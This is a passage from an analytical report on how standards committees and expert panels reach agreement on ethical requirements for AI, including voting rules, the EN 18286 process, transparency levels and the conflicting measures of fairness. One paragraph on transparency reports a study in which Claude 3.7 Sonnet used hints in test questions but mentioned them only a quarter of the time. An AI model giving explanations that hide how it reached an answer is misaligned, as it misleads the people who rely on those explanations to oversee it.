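Where panellists live seems to matter less than one might expect. SHERPA's respondents were probably mostly European and didn't agree, while the FUTURE-AI consortium spanned 50 countries and did, though its members may have read the same journals and attended the same conferences. Seringa and colleagues invited legal scholars and ethicists from outside their team, but none could take part. The panel therefore voted on ethical requirements without a trained ethicist, and the absence of these experts may partly explain its agreement. The survey also collected nothing linking votes to countries, so no one can check whether the six panellists from outside Portugal voted differently.

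### Persuasion or conformity

The Delphi procedure can also produce agreement by itself. Members are anonymous, so they don't have to contradict a colleague in public, but they still learn from the feedback what the majority thinks. Suppose the expert who gave the 0.05 limit a 3 learns that the median is 7 and moves up to 6. The expert may have found the other members' arguments convincing, or may have grown tired of being the outlier. The final percentage is the same either way, but a standards committee has reason to take the new rating more seriously than the old one only if the arguments changed the expert's mind.

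The best available figure suggests that feedback changes few ratings. In Autenrieth's study, 87.8% of individual ratings stayed the same between the second and third rounds, after the experts had seen the group's judgements. This counts against strong pressure to conform, at least on that panel, and against the hope that experts will reason their way to agreement once they see each other's views. The figure doesn't show why the other 12.2% changed. Only 17 of the 23 experts took part in the third round, and the disputed items had been reworded, so the two late agreements could have come from dropouts or clearer text rather than persuasion.

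The other studies have similar problems. Seringa and colleagues rephrased some items and added four panellists between rounds, and neither they nor Stahl and colleagues could track individuals from one round to the next. Full anonymity isn't necessary for honest answers. *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care* (2026), a Delphi study in an especially value-laden field, gave each participant an anonymised identifier. Such identifiers let organisers see whose ratings changed. To find out why, organisers could show half the panel only the group's ratings and the other half only its arguments, then compare the changes. None of the six studies in the table made this comparison.

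Several of the panels also ended with a meeting, which brings back some of the pressures that the Delphi method was meant to avoid. At the STANDING Together meeting, members amended each recommendation live on a screen and then voted. If 10% or more abstained, the vote didn't count, and the chair invited the abstainers to explain themselves. This can bring out a good objection, but it also makes abstaining uncomfortable. Martinez-Martin's panel met on Zoom to discuss the statements with the most and the least agreement. Even so, its members still disagreed about whether autonomous AI is distinctive enough to need changes to research ethics. Their recommendations didn't depend on the answer, much as Sunstein's theory of agreement without shared reasons would predict.

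### Recording disagreement, with or without AI

Some organisers already publish what their panels rejected. Seringa and colleagues list all eight failed items with percentages, and Martinez-Martin prints the four divisive statements. A committee writing a standard on health AI could learn as much from these lists as from the recommendations, because they show which parts of a draft are likely to meet resistance.

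Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, go further. They argue that percentage rules can suppress dissent and hide the conditions that experts attach to their answers. In their version, developed at Google Research, every expert has to give reasons, and the organisers sort each item into one of four categories:

- **Strong consensus:** at least 75% agree, for reasons they clearly share.
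- **Conditional consensus:** the ratings vary, but the reasons show that experts would agree under stated conditions.
- **Operational consensus:** 67% to 74% lean the same way, and the rest have only minor reservations.
- **Divergent:** neither the ratings nor the reasons can be reconciled.

The AI assistant, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, summarises published evidence and answers the same questions as the panel. In a first test, it reproduced 95% of the conclusions of six earlier expert groups on subjects such as insomnia and back pain. Speed and Metwally then ran panels of six senior experts on endurance running and strength training. They report that the AI's answers did not reflect practical experience, and that in the strength-training study they differed from the panel's on four items that required judgement about context.

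Those subjects differ from ethics because research can show whether a training plan works, so a summary of the evidence gives experts a basis for their judgements. No such evidence could show that 0.05 is a fair limit, and an AI system that summarised the literature on fairness might mostly repeat views from the countries that publish the most. The AI also does little to preserve dissent in this design. A human facilitator coded all the written reasons and decided whether a split counted as conditional agreement. This gives one person a great deal of power over the result, especially if the panel is divided over values and the sponsor wants a consensus.

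The categories could still be useful without the AI. If the three Indian experts had rated the 0.05 limit low because it ignored caste, the facilitator could ask whether they would accept the limit alongside a test for caste. If they would, the facilitator should report a conditional consensus, and a committee could write the condition into the standard. If they objected to any fixed limit, the item would belong under "divergent", even though 70% of the panel had voted for it.

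## How standards committees reach consensus and what their votes show

Unlike a Delphi panel, which votes on one item at a time, a standards committee has to agree on a whole document. It does so in stages, and different people decide at each stage. Experts can therefore agree unanimously on a text that national standards bodies then vote down. This happened in January 2026 to the first standard for the EU's AI Act.

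### From proposal to publication

Suppose DIN, the German standards body, wants SC 42 to write an international standard for testing hiring software, with a limit of 0.05 on the gap in shortlisting rates. ISO/IEC rules set out six stages for such a project, plus an optional preliminary stage for subjects that aren't ready. The participating members, which are the national bodies that have committed to active work in the committee, make most of the decisions. Other national bodies can follow the work as observers.

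| Stage | Document | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Participating members vote, normally for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting approve, and at least five of them supply experts |
| Preparation | Working draft | A working group of experts writes the text | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment for at least eight weeks | The chair finds that there is consensus |
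| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote for 12 weeks | A formal majority |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies vote for six weeks | The same majority |
| Publication | International Standard | The central office corrects errors and publishes | No further vote |

The project leader has to set national positions aside, so a German project leader shouldn't push the 0.05 limit on DIN's behalf. National interests matter again at the committee stage, where the committee has to respond to every comment and may circulate several drafts before the chair finds a consensus.

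ISO/IEC automatically cancel a project that hasn't reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. If members can't settle all the technical issues in time, they can publish a Technical Specification instead. If the only objections to the hiring standard were to its 0.05 limit, DIN would have a strong reason to drop the limit and save the rest. A finished standard may therefore lack a threshold as much because of the deadline as because of anyone's view of fairness.

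### When opposition counts as sustained

At the committee stage, consensus depends on whether any opposition is "sustained". ISO/IEC treat opposition as sustained only if someone expressed it at a minuted meeting, an important part of a concerned interest maintains it, and it is incompatible with the committee's consensus. The committee's leadership decides case by case which interests are concerned.

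Suppose the Indian delegates object that the hiring draft has a test for sex but none for caste. An informal complaint doesn't count, but if they raise the point in a minuted meeting and stick to it, the chair has to decide whether they are an important part of a concerned interest. A chair who thinks mainly of software vendors might decide they are not, record the objection and carry on. A chair who thinks of job applicants might decide they are, and would then have to try to resolve the objection, perhaps by adding caste to the list.

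If that failed and the chair moved on, the Indian delegates could appeal. If the chair is unsure whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the participating members may be enough to send it to the enquiry stage.

Outside organisations with liaison status, such as an international consumer federation, can comment but not vote. ISO and IEC tell committees not to assume that a liaison organisation's refusal to support a text is sustained opposition. A group that represents applicants could therefore object throughout, and the committee could still declare consensus.

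Two chairs could hear the same objections and disagree about whether there is consensus, whereas an 80% rule gives the same answer whoever applies it to a given set of Delphi ratings.

### One vote under four rules

From the enquiry stage onwards, the idea of sustained opposition no longer applies and only votes matter. ISO/IEC approve a draft if it passes two tests:

- At least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour.
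- No more than a quarter of all votes, including those of other national bodies, are against.

Abstentions don't count. If 20 participating members vote for the hiring standard and 8 vote against, it passes the two-thirds test, since 20 of 28 is 71%, but fails the quarter test, since 8 of 28 is 29%. If six other national bodies also vote in favour, the opponents are 8 of 34, or 24%, and the draft passes, although no participating member has changed its vote.

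If only participating members vote, the two-thirds test is redundant, because a draft with at most a quarter of the votes against it has at least three-quarters in favour. The test matters when other bodies also vote. If participating members vote 18 to 10 in favour, support among them is 64%, and the draft fails however many other bodies vote for it.

ISO/IEC also discard negative votes submitted without technical comments. A national body with a moral objection therefore has to put it in technical form, for instance by proposing a different number or another attribute to test. If two of the eight opponents wrote only that the standard was unjust, the count would become 20 to 6, with 23% opposed, and the draft would pass without outside help.

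A national body cannot vote yes on condition that the committee changes something. If India's standards body agrees with forty pages of a draft but objects to one figure, it must still accept or reject the whole draft. A positive vote is therefore poor evidence that a country endorses any particular requirement. A Delphi study is more informative about agreement on individual requirements.

Under the European bodies' internal regulations (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), CEN adopts a standard if at least 55% of the votes are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of the votes after weighting by country. Each JTC 21 project follows the rules of whichever body leads it.

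The population test gives large countries great power. If all 27 EU members voted and only Germany, France and Italy opposed a draft, it would get 89% of the votes but fail, because the other 24 countries have only about 53% of the EU's population. In an ISO/IEC ballot, where countries as different in size as India and Luxembourg have one vote each, the same three opponents would make up 11% of the vote and the draft would pass.

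CEN-CENELEC counts votes twice on standards that the European Commission has requested, according to its *Voting policy*. One count covers all members, and the other covers only "Blue-type" members, broadly those from the EU and the wider single market. If the results differ, the Blue-type result decides. CEN-CENELEC introduced this rule to comply with a change in EU law. The British and Turkish standards bodies can therefore vote on standards for the AI Act, but they can't get one adopted if the Blue-type members vote it down.

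CEN's members must adopt a European Standard as a national standard without altering it, even if they voted against it. They also may not publish conflicting national standards while work on it is under way. By contrast, a country that votes against an ISO standard can decline to adopt it.

IEEE forms a balloting group of individuals or of organisations, rather than voting by country. At least 75% of the group must normally return a ballot, and 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. One company could fill the group with its own people, but IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* requires participants to disclose their employers and other affiliations, and committees to watch for dominance by any one interest, individual or organisation.

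| Body | Rule | Result with 20 for and 8 against |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, at most a quarter of all votes against | Fails (29% against) |
| CEN | 55% of votes and 65% of population in favour | Enough votes (71%), so the outcome depends on population |
| CENELEC | Simple majority and 71% of weighted votes in favour | Enough votes, so the outcome depends on the weights |
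| IEEE | 75% of ballots returned, 75% in favour | Fails (71% in favour) |

### How the first standard for the AI Act passed

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the only standard so far to complete the European route. JTC 21's working group agreed unanimously on the draft on 14 October 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce for groups with few people on the committees. The enquiry opened that month and ended in January 2026.

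The draft failed because too few national members voted for it and those in favour represented too little of the population, and it drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's February 2026 newsletter. The working group had backed the text unanimously in October, but its members had spent months on it together, while national bodies consult people who had not.

The vote doesn't show that most of Europe rejected the content. In October, CEN and CENELEC had decided that drafts that passed the enquiry vote could be published directly, with comments held over for the next version. So a national body that wanted changes in this version had good reason to vote no. Outsiders can't easily check whether any body voted no for that reason, because work in progress is confidential.

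The project editor proposed a response to each comment, and experts scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to deal with requests for reconsideration. Formal voting closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025). According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October 2026.

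Those last three months were more than a formality, because the European Commission reviews the substance of each finished standard and cites only those that accurately reflect the law, according to its *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*. A standard can therefore have no legal effect even if European countries followed every rule in agreeing on it. Commission officials also attend JTC 21's meetings as observers.

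Since the citation, a provider that follows EN 18286 has had a presumption of conformity, chiefly with the quality management duties in Article 17 of the AI Act. The screening vendor could use the standard to show the German authorities that it has a proper system for managing its work. The vendor would get no presumption that its training data are good enough or that its software treats women fairly.

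Under the October 2025 draft, the provider needs a strategy for complying with the law, named people with responsibility for it, and procedures for design, testing, data management, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. An annex offers guidance on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. The draft sets no level of fairness or transparency that a system must reach. According to its introduction, "quality" can mean compliance with all the requirements of the AI Act that apply to providers, but the Act has no figure for an acceptable gap in shortlisting rates.

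EN 18286 is modest evidence on whether countries can agree about ethical properties, because the text they eventually voted for leaves out the contested levels. CEN-CENELEC writes in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that "This standard changes everything", which may be true for a firm that had no compliance procedures.

### The shortcuts of October 2025

The decision to allow direct publication was part of a larger effort to speed things up. The standards for the AI Act had been due in August 2025, and JTC 21 was going to miss that date by a year or more. On 30 September, the technical board that oversees the work postponed all new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. Two weeks later, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package, with two measures:

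- If the enquiry on a draft is positive, they can publish it without the formal vote that normally follows.
- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments".

The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025) by the law firm CMS. The boards therefore shortened the process for some of the subjects that require the most value judgements from drafters.

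On 23 October, MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that the leaders of several drafting projects had objected in a letter to handing the texts to handpicked experts. They considered this contrary to the standards bodies' internal rules and to the core principles of standardisation. CMS reported that drafters had warned that the streamlined process could seriously harm standardisation.

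In CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the two bodies called the package "exceptional and temporary". They argued that they had to balance inclusiveness and consensus against delivering on time, and that the working groups would still see each draft before a public enquiry open to all national members. The chair of JTC 21 also drew up an implementation plan meant to take the experts' concerns into account.

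The defence of skipping the formal vote is fairly good, because ISO/IEC also let a committee publish a draft straight after a successful enquiry, when the national bodies have already voted once. But ISO/IEC allow this only when the committee plans no technical changes. CEN-CENELEC would have left comments for the next version, so a standard could have gained legal effect while JTC 21 was still working through the objections to it.

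The protesters have the better case on the drafting group. A working group that receives a nearly finished text for final comments has much less influence than one that writes it. The later enquiry can't fully make up for that, because national bodies vote on the whole document and might accept a poor clause on bias to get the rest.

Still, the enquiry was a real check, because national members used it to stop EN 18286. The standard then had to go through the formal vote after all.

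### The drafts closer to how a system behaves

EN 18286 is about the provider of an AI system. JTC 21's other drafts deal more directly with what the system does, but Portail Qualité still listed the main ones as under development in July 2026. SC 42 has its own texts on most of the same subjects.

| Subject | SC 42's text | European draft | State of the European draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | None specific to the Act | prEN 18228 | At enquiry from May 2026 |
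| Logging | ISO/IEC 24970, in development | prEN 18229-1 | Submitted to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | ISO/IEC 12792:2025, a taxonomy | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | ISO/IEC 42105, guidance, in development | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
| Bias | ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024, on treating unwanted bias | prEN 18283 | In development, July 2026 |
| Data quality | ISO/IEC 5259 series | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 |
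| Accuracy and robustness | ISO/IEC 24029 series, on the robustness of neural networks | A separate draft | Working group's text due to go to the Commission, February 2026 |

In February, a single draft still covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, JTC 21 had split it into three, and the logging draft was ahead of the other two. The drafts on bias and data quality went through a three-day workshop in Delft in January, and the working group hoped to send them to the Commission by 15 June, before any public enquiry.

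CEN's draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, shows how far a European text can go in specifying a system. The system "shall be designed and implemented" so that it can record events automatically, a requirement that a laboratory could test. The provider determines how traceable the system needs to be for its purpose, and has extra duties if the possible harm has certain characteristics. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep the logs until someone could identify it.

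How long the screening vendor must keep its logs would depend largely on whether a lost job counts as irreversible harm. If it does, the vendor has to keep them long enough for a rejected applicant to discover discrimination. Under the draft, the vendor makes that judgement, at least initially, but doesn't choose what follows from it. This is more demanding than a free choice of retention period, though it still isn't a numerical threshold that applies to everyone.

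The draft on data quality is to define metrics for characteristics such as how representative a dataset is, which would provide a common way to measure them. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) is meant to include methods for judging whether a provider's measures reduce risk to an acceptable level. If it only sets out how to make that judgement, the countries voting on it won't have to agree on what level of risk is acceptable.

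Work on quality management is finished, logging and risk are at the enquiry stage, and bias is behind them. This order fits the idea that texts move more slowly the closer they come to a value judgement, but accuracy and robustness aren't finished either, and they are largely technical subjects.

There are other possible explanations. *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, by Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, describes disputes over working methods and participation among hundreds of experts from 35 countries. Smith also points out that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art. And standards are often late. Smith mentions that the revision of the European cement standard has dragged on for over a decade, and moral disagreement is unlikely to be the cause.

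### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Because of the delay, companies would have had to comply without harmonised standards.

The Commission responded by proposing that providers should have to apply the high-risk rules only once support tools, including standards, were available, as ETUC's newsletter of December 2025 explained. Under this proposal, committee members could have helped to delay a law, which elected legislators had already passed, by failing to agree on a standard.

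Parliament and the member states adopted the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in July 2026. In its preamble, they blame the "delayed preparation of standards", along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment, for making compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Recruitment comes under the earlier date, so the German applicant has to wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protections.

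Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had worried that standards bodies would do the real rule-making under the Act. The postponement shows that the law's timetable also came to depend partly on whether those bodies could agree.

### Where European drafts depart from ISO texts

JTC 21 adopts SC 42's texts where it can, which saves time. In early 2026, CEN and CENELEC held an enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. But they didn't intend it to become a harmonised standard, so even if it became a European Standard, complying with it wouldn't give anyone a presumption of conformity.

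On logging, JTC 21 has built on SC 42's work. ISO and IEC lead the drafting of ISO/IEC 24970, and the European draft incorporates it by reference, then adds what the AI Act requires. The additions include rules for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, and a narrower sense of traceability, under which the logs must let an authority verify that the system was working within its intended purpose.

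The European drafts differ from ISO texts mainly because they have to support a particular law, which changes even basic definitions such as "harm". ISO and IEC's general safety standards define harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. The European logging draft defines it as injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, and includes damage to property only if it leads to one of these. A hiring system that discriminates without injuring anyone therefore causes harm under the European definition, though it might not under the ISO and IEC one.

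So the split begins with vocabulary, where agreement was supposed to be easiest. SC 42 could adopt the wider definition of harm, since many countries protect people against discrimination. But the European texts also rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to define fundamental rights, while Brazil and India define them in their own constitutions.

Some people dispute the need for separate European texts. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy* reports that many people wanted the European work to pause until it was clear how its results would fit with SC 42's. The Center argues that global standards would not undermine the Act's requirements, and it describes the Commission as determined to prevent that alternative from being considered.

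The screening vendor could manage its work under ISO/IEC 42001 for its Indian customer and EN 18286 for its German one. A table in the draft of EN 18286 matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so the vendor could use many of the same procedures and records for both. It would still have to show the German authorities how those procedures meet the AI Act's requirements.

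## Whether an ethical property can be measured without choosing between values

Standards committees would have an easier task if testers could measure an ethical property the way they measure voltage, because people who disagreed about what is desirable could still accept the same reading. This works fairly well for some kinds of transparency but much less well for fairness, because reasonable measures of fairness conflict and someone has to choose between them before testing starts.

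### Transparency in graded levels

IEEE 7001, a transparency standard published in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022), is the most favourable case. IEEE says it covers software that could cause economic or societal harm, so it can apply to job screening. *IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper by members of the group that drafted the standard, explains how they made transparency testable. A tester can check whether a system has a feature that informs a particular group of people, even though transparency isn't a single physical quantity. The drafters therefore ranked such features from level 1 to level 5 for each of five groups.

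For the users of a robot, level 1 is a manual and level 2 an interactive simulation. At level 3 the robot can explain what it has just done, and at level 4 it can answer "what would you do if...?" For accident investigators, level 1 is a recording of the robot's surroundings and level 2 a time-stamped log of its inputs and outputs. Higher levels add its decisions, then the reasons for them, and finally tools for viewing the log. An assessment of the screening software might look like this:

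| Group | Level reached | What the tester finds |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 3 | A guide to how the software ranks applicants, and a button that gives the reasons for a ranking |
| General public | 1 | A notice on the application form that software will score the application |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A description of the system and of how the vendor validated it |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A time-stamped log of applications, recruiters' settings and scores |
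| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can obtain |

An employer can't tell from the table whether these levels are high enough. A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so the vendor could comply just by writing the guide. *IEEE P7001* warns that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading and recommends an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels a system needs.

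The drafters still made some value judgements, such as choosing the five groups and deciding that the higher levels should push designers beyond current practice. Most of these choices have little effect, since a buyer can ignore a level they think is pointless. The definition of users matters more in hiring. It covers people who interact with a system briefly as well as those who use it every day, so both applicants and recruiters could count. If an assessor accepts a button on the recruiter's screen as meeting level 3, the applicant may never see an explanation.

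In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) asked designers and developers whether the levels made sense in practice. They showed each of 22 interviewees one of the first three user levels and a scenario from the standard's appendices for which IEEE recommends those levels. Four interviewees found the level appropriate, eleven only under certain conditions, and seven rejected it. The levels did worst in the scenario closest to job screening, which was about explaining credit scores to loan applicants. One interviewee pointed out that people who have been refused a loan need to know what they can do next.

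The sample was small, about half the interviewees worked in France, and designers can't speak for applicants. But one of their complaints is directly relevant to testing. Level 1 requires "accessible information", and an engineer said it was impossible to judge whether a system provided this without knowing who the users were and what they needed. Two laboratories may therefore disagree on whether a guide is accessible, even though they will agree on whether a log exists.

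Explanations have also become harder to test since the standard appeared. In 2021, a robot that could explain its last action was beyond the state of the art. Today a language model can produce a plausible reason for any ranking in seconds. IEEE's definition of transparency requires the information to be truthful, but a fluent explanation may be false. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. A tester who checks only that the explanation button works would give a system the same transparency level whether its explanations were true or invented.

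### From many observations to one score

Buyers may prefer a single grade to a table of levels. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) proposes a label, modelled on the energy label for fridges, that grades AI systems from A to G on each of six values, including transparency, justice and privacy. The German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, led the group.

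The grades come from the group's VCIO model, which stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. For the value of transparency, for example, one criterion is that people can access the relevant information, and an indicator for that criterion is who can access information about the data and the model. The observables are the possible findings, ranked from best to worst: everyone, all the people directly affected, only intermediaries such as regulators and courts, or nobody.

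The group acknowledges that nobody can deduce the lower steps from the higher ones, and that each step needs its own value judgement. In its example of a lake, people who drink the water want a low phosphate level, while people who fish there want a higher one, so "water quality" doesn't determine which reading is good. The ranking for access to information has the same problem, because it treats wider access as better, which a company worried about trade secrets or security would dispute.

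Someone also has to decide how to combine the findings. If the screening software gets A, A, B and F on four transparency indicators, and A counts as 1 and F as 6, the average is 2.5, halfway between B and C. If the overall grade can't be higher than the lowest indicator grade, the result is F. The AI Ethics Impact Group prefers minimum requirements to averages because it considers all the indicators equally important, which is a judgement about weights. It expects that setting those minimums will take extensive negotiation with everyone involved.

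The label is only meant to describe a system. Regulators and buyers would decide what grade a particular use requires by considering how much harm the system could do and how far people depend on its decisions. The same software could therefore have the same grade everywhere but be acceptable in one country and not in another.

VDE published the VCIO model as a specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (2022), without first releasing a draft. IEEE then used it as one of three sources for a joint specification that rates systems on six principles instead of passing or failing them (CASADOMO, 2024). VDE has since worked with partners including PwC Germany and Fraunhofer on a quality standard for low-risk AI systems (VDE, 2025). Graded descriptions are therefore spreading, but so far through associations and their partners, without a vote by national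 standards bodies.

Experts can also set the weights. In one trial, thirteen specialists from finance, universities, consultancy and the public sector met to quantify the transparency of AI credit scoring. At the start, the organisers asked them to accept that a credit-scoring system is ethical if it follows ethical principles, "particularly transparency". Three teams proposed fifteen measurable characteristics, such as the share of users who report understanding the tool, and the whole group then chose five.

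Ten of the participants went on to weight the five characteristics, and the organisers averaged their answers. If each characteristic has a value *K* between 0 and 1, the score is

0.27*K*₁ + 0.25*K*₂ + 0.18*K*₃ + 0.13*K*₄ + 0.17*K*₅

The participants also stated what values they would expect at each level of quality, which put "low" at 0.36 and "satisfactory" at 0.48. The result for credit scoring was 0.38. The organisers derived that figure from the group's general impression of credit scoring, not from scores for actual products, which the experts had declined to give because they doubted they could do so accurately.

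The weights can decide which product scores higher overall. Suppose two products both score 0.5 on the three middle characteristics. The first product scores 0.9 on the first characteristic and 0.1 on the last, while the second scores 0.5 and 0.6. With the group's weights, the first product wins by 0.54 to 0.52. With equal weights, the second wins by 0.52 to 0.50. A standard could fix one set of weights so that laboratories agree on the winner, but their agreement would depend on a committee's decision about which characteristics matter most.

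### Why fairness measures conflict

The problem with measuring fairness arises before anyone adds up scores. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each apply for jobs, and 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second are qualified. Hiring software selects 500 people from the first group, of whom 400 are qualified, and 200 from the second, of whom 160 are qualified.

By two measures, the software treats the groups identically. In each group, 80% of the people it selects are qualified (its precision), and it selects 80% of the qualified people (its recall). But it selects 20% of the unqualified people in the first group (100 of 500) and only 5% in the second (40 of 800). An unqualified applicant from the first group is therefore four times as likely to get an interview as one from the second.

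This isn't a flaw in the software. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, then

share of unqualified people selected = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

Precision and recall are the same for both groups, so only the first factor differs. It is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the first group and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the second. The vendor can remove the difference only by making precision or recall unequal between the groups.

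| What the vendor makes equal | What then differs (first group, second group) |
|---|---|
| Precision (80%) and recall (80%) | Unqualified people selected: 20%, 5% |
| Recall (80%) and unqualified people selected (20%) | Precision: 80%, 50% |
| Precision (80%) and unqualified people selected (5%) | Recall: 20%, 80% |

In the second row, half the people shortlisted from the second group are unqualified, and recruiters may learn to distrust everyone from that group. In the third row, a qualified applicant from the first group has only a one-in-five chance of an interview. Equal selection rates don't avoid these kinds of problems either. If the software selects 500 people from each group, at least 300 of those from the second group must be unqualified.

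Alexandra Chouldechova proved the general result for yes-or-no predictions in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had found a similar conflict for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their first condition is that a score means the same in both groups, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified whichever group they belong to. The other two are that qualified people get the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people do too. No method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same share of qualified people.

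Both papers followed a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher-risk. The developer replied that a given score was equally predictive for both groups. Each side had picked a reasonable measure, but the software couldn't satisfy both because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed.

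Experts can reduce the conflict. More accurate software makes fewer mistakes, so there are fewer to distribute unfairly. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell et al., 2023) found that many models can come close to satisfying several measures at once if a small margin of error is allowed. This is useful to a vendor, but deciding how large a margin to tolerate is the same kind of question as deciding whether a gap of 0.06 is acceptable.

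A more radical reply, from the philosopher Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), is that most of these measures aren't about fairness at all. Hedden describes an imaginary prediction method that seems perfectly fair but violates every standard criterion except the condition that a score mean the same in every group. If Hedden is right, the conflict is much less troubling, because a fair system need not meet the other criteria. But a committee that relied on this argument would be taking sides in a philosophical dispute, and applicants who wanted equal chances of an interview would have no reason to defer to it.

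Experts are still needed to check that a standard doesn't demand the impossible. In the AI Ethics Impact Group's illustration of justice, the best finding for one indicator is that "demographic parity, equality of odds and opportunities are ensured". This means that both groups have the same selection rate, the same share of qualified people selected (*t*) and the same share of unqualified people selected (*f*). A group's selection rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. When *p* is 0.5 in one group and 0.2 in the other, the two rates can be equal only if *t* = *f*, so qualified people are no more likely to be selected than unqualified ones. Software that picked applicants at random would get the top grade, and useful software would not. (The group presented its tables as work in progress.)

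### Who picks the fairness measure

The ISO/IEC documents on bias mostly leave this choice to the organisation. SC 42's technical report on bias, ISO/IEC TR 24027, describes several measures, including equal selection rates and equal error rates, but requires none of them. Its later specification on treating unwanted bias, ISO/IEC TS 12791, offers techniques for reducing bias at each stage of a system's life, but the organisation must first decide which bias is unwanted, as it must under the draft European bias standard.

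IEEE's bias standard, IEEE 7003, similarly establishes processes to help organisations define, measure and reduce bias, according to DLA Piper's *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025). The checklist that the EU's expert group on AI produced to accompany its ethics guidelines takes a similar approach. In *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023) tried the checklist on three pilot projects in healthcare for older people. Each project's team scored itself from 0 to 4 on seven requirements, and the tool then generated recommendations. There were 43 on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, the most for any requirement, including advice to define fairness, consult the affected communities about the definition and choose numerical measures for it.

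Legislators and regulators have been more willing to choose. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring that generally treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The screening software shortlists 240 women for every 300 men, a ratio of 0.80, so it just passes this test, but it would fail the limit of 0.05 on the difference between the rates.

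A more selective employer could get the opposite result. If the software shortlists 30 of 1,000 men and 21 of 1,000 women, the difference is only 0.009, well within the limit of 0.05, but the ratio is 0.70, which breaches the four-fifths rule. Both formulas compare the same two selection rates, and neither is more scientific.

New York City has standardised a measure of bias in automated hiring tools without setting a minimum ratio that tools must reach. Under a law enforced since July 2023, employers using these tools need an independent bias audit every year and must publish selection rates, and the ratios between them, by sex and by race or ethnicity. This approach is close to what Laux and colleagues recommend. The city still made a value judgement when it chose selection rates, because an audit can comply fully with the law without showing whether the software overlooks more qualified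 women than qualified men.

### Whether a measure captures what it is named after

The figures of 500 and 200 qualified applicants depend on someone being able to tell who is qualified. In practice the vendor would need a stand-in for qualification, such as the performance ratings of people the employer hired earlier. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach use the social-science idea of construct validity to analyse such cases. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as skill, risk or fairness. A measure has construct validity if it captures the construct and not merely something correlated with it.

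Suppose managers have habitually underrated people from the second group. The data mark 800 of that group's applicants as unqualified, but 100 of them would do the job well. The software selects 5% of the 800, and if it selects the same share of those 100, it selects five. Counting these 100, the group has 300 qualified applicants, of whom the software selects 165, or 55%. The test report would still show 80%, the same as for the first group.

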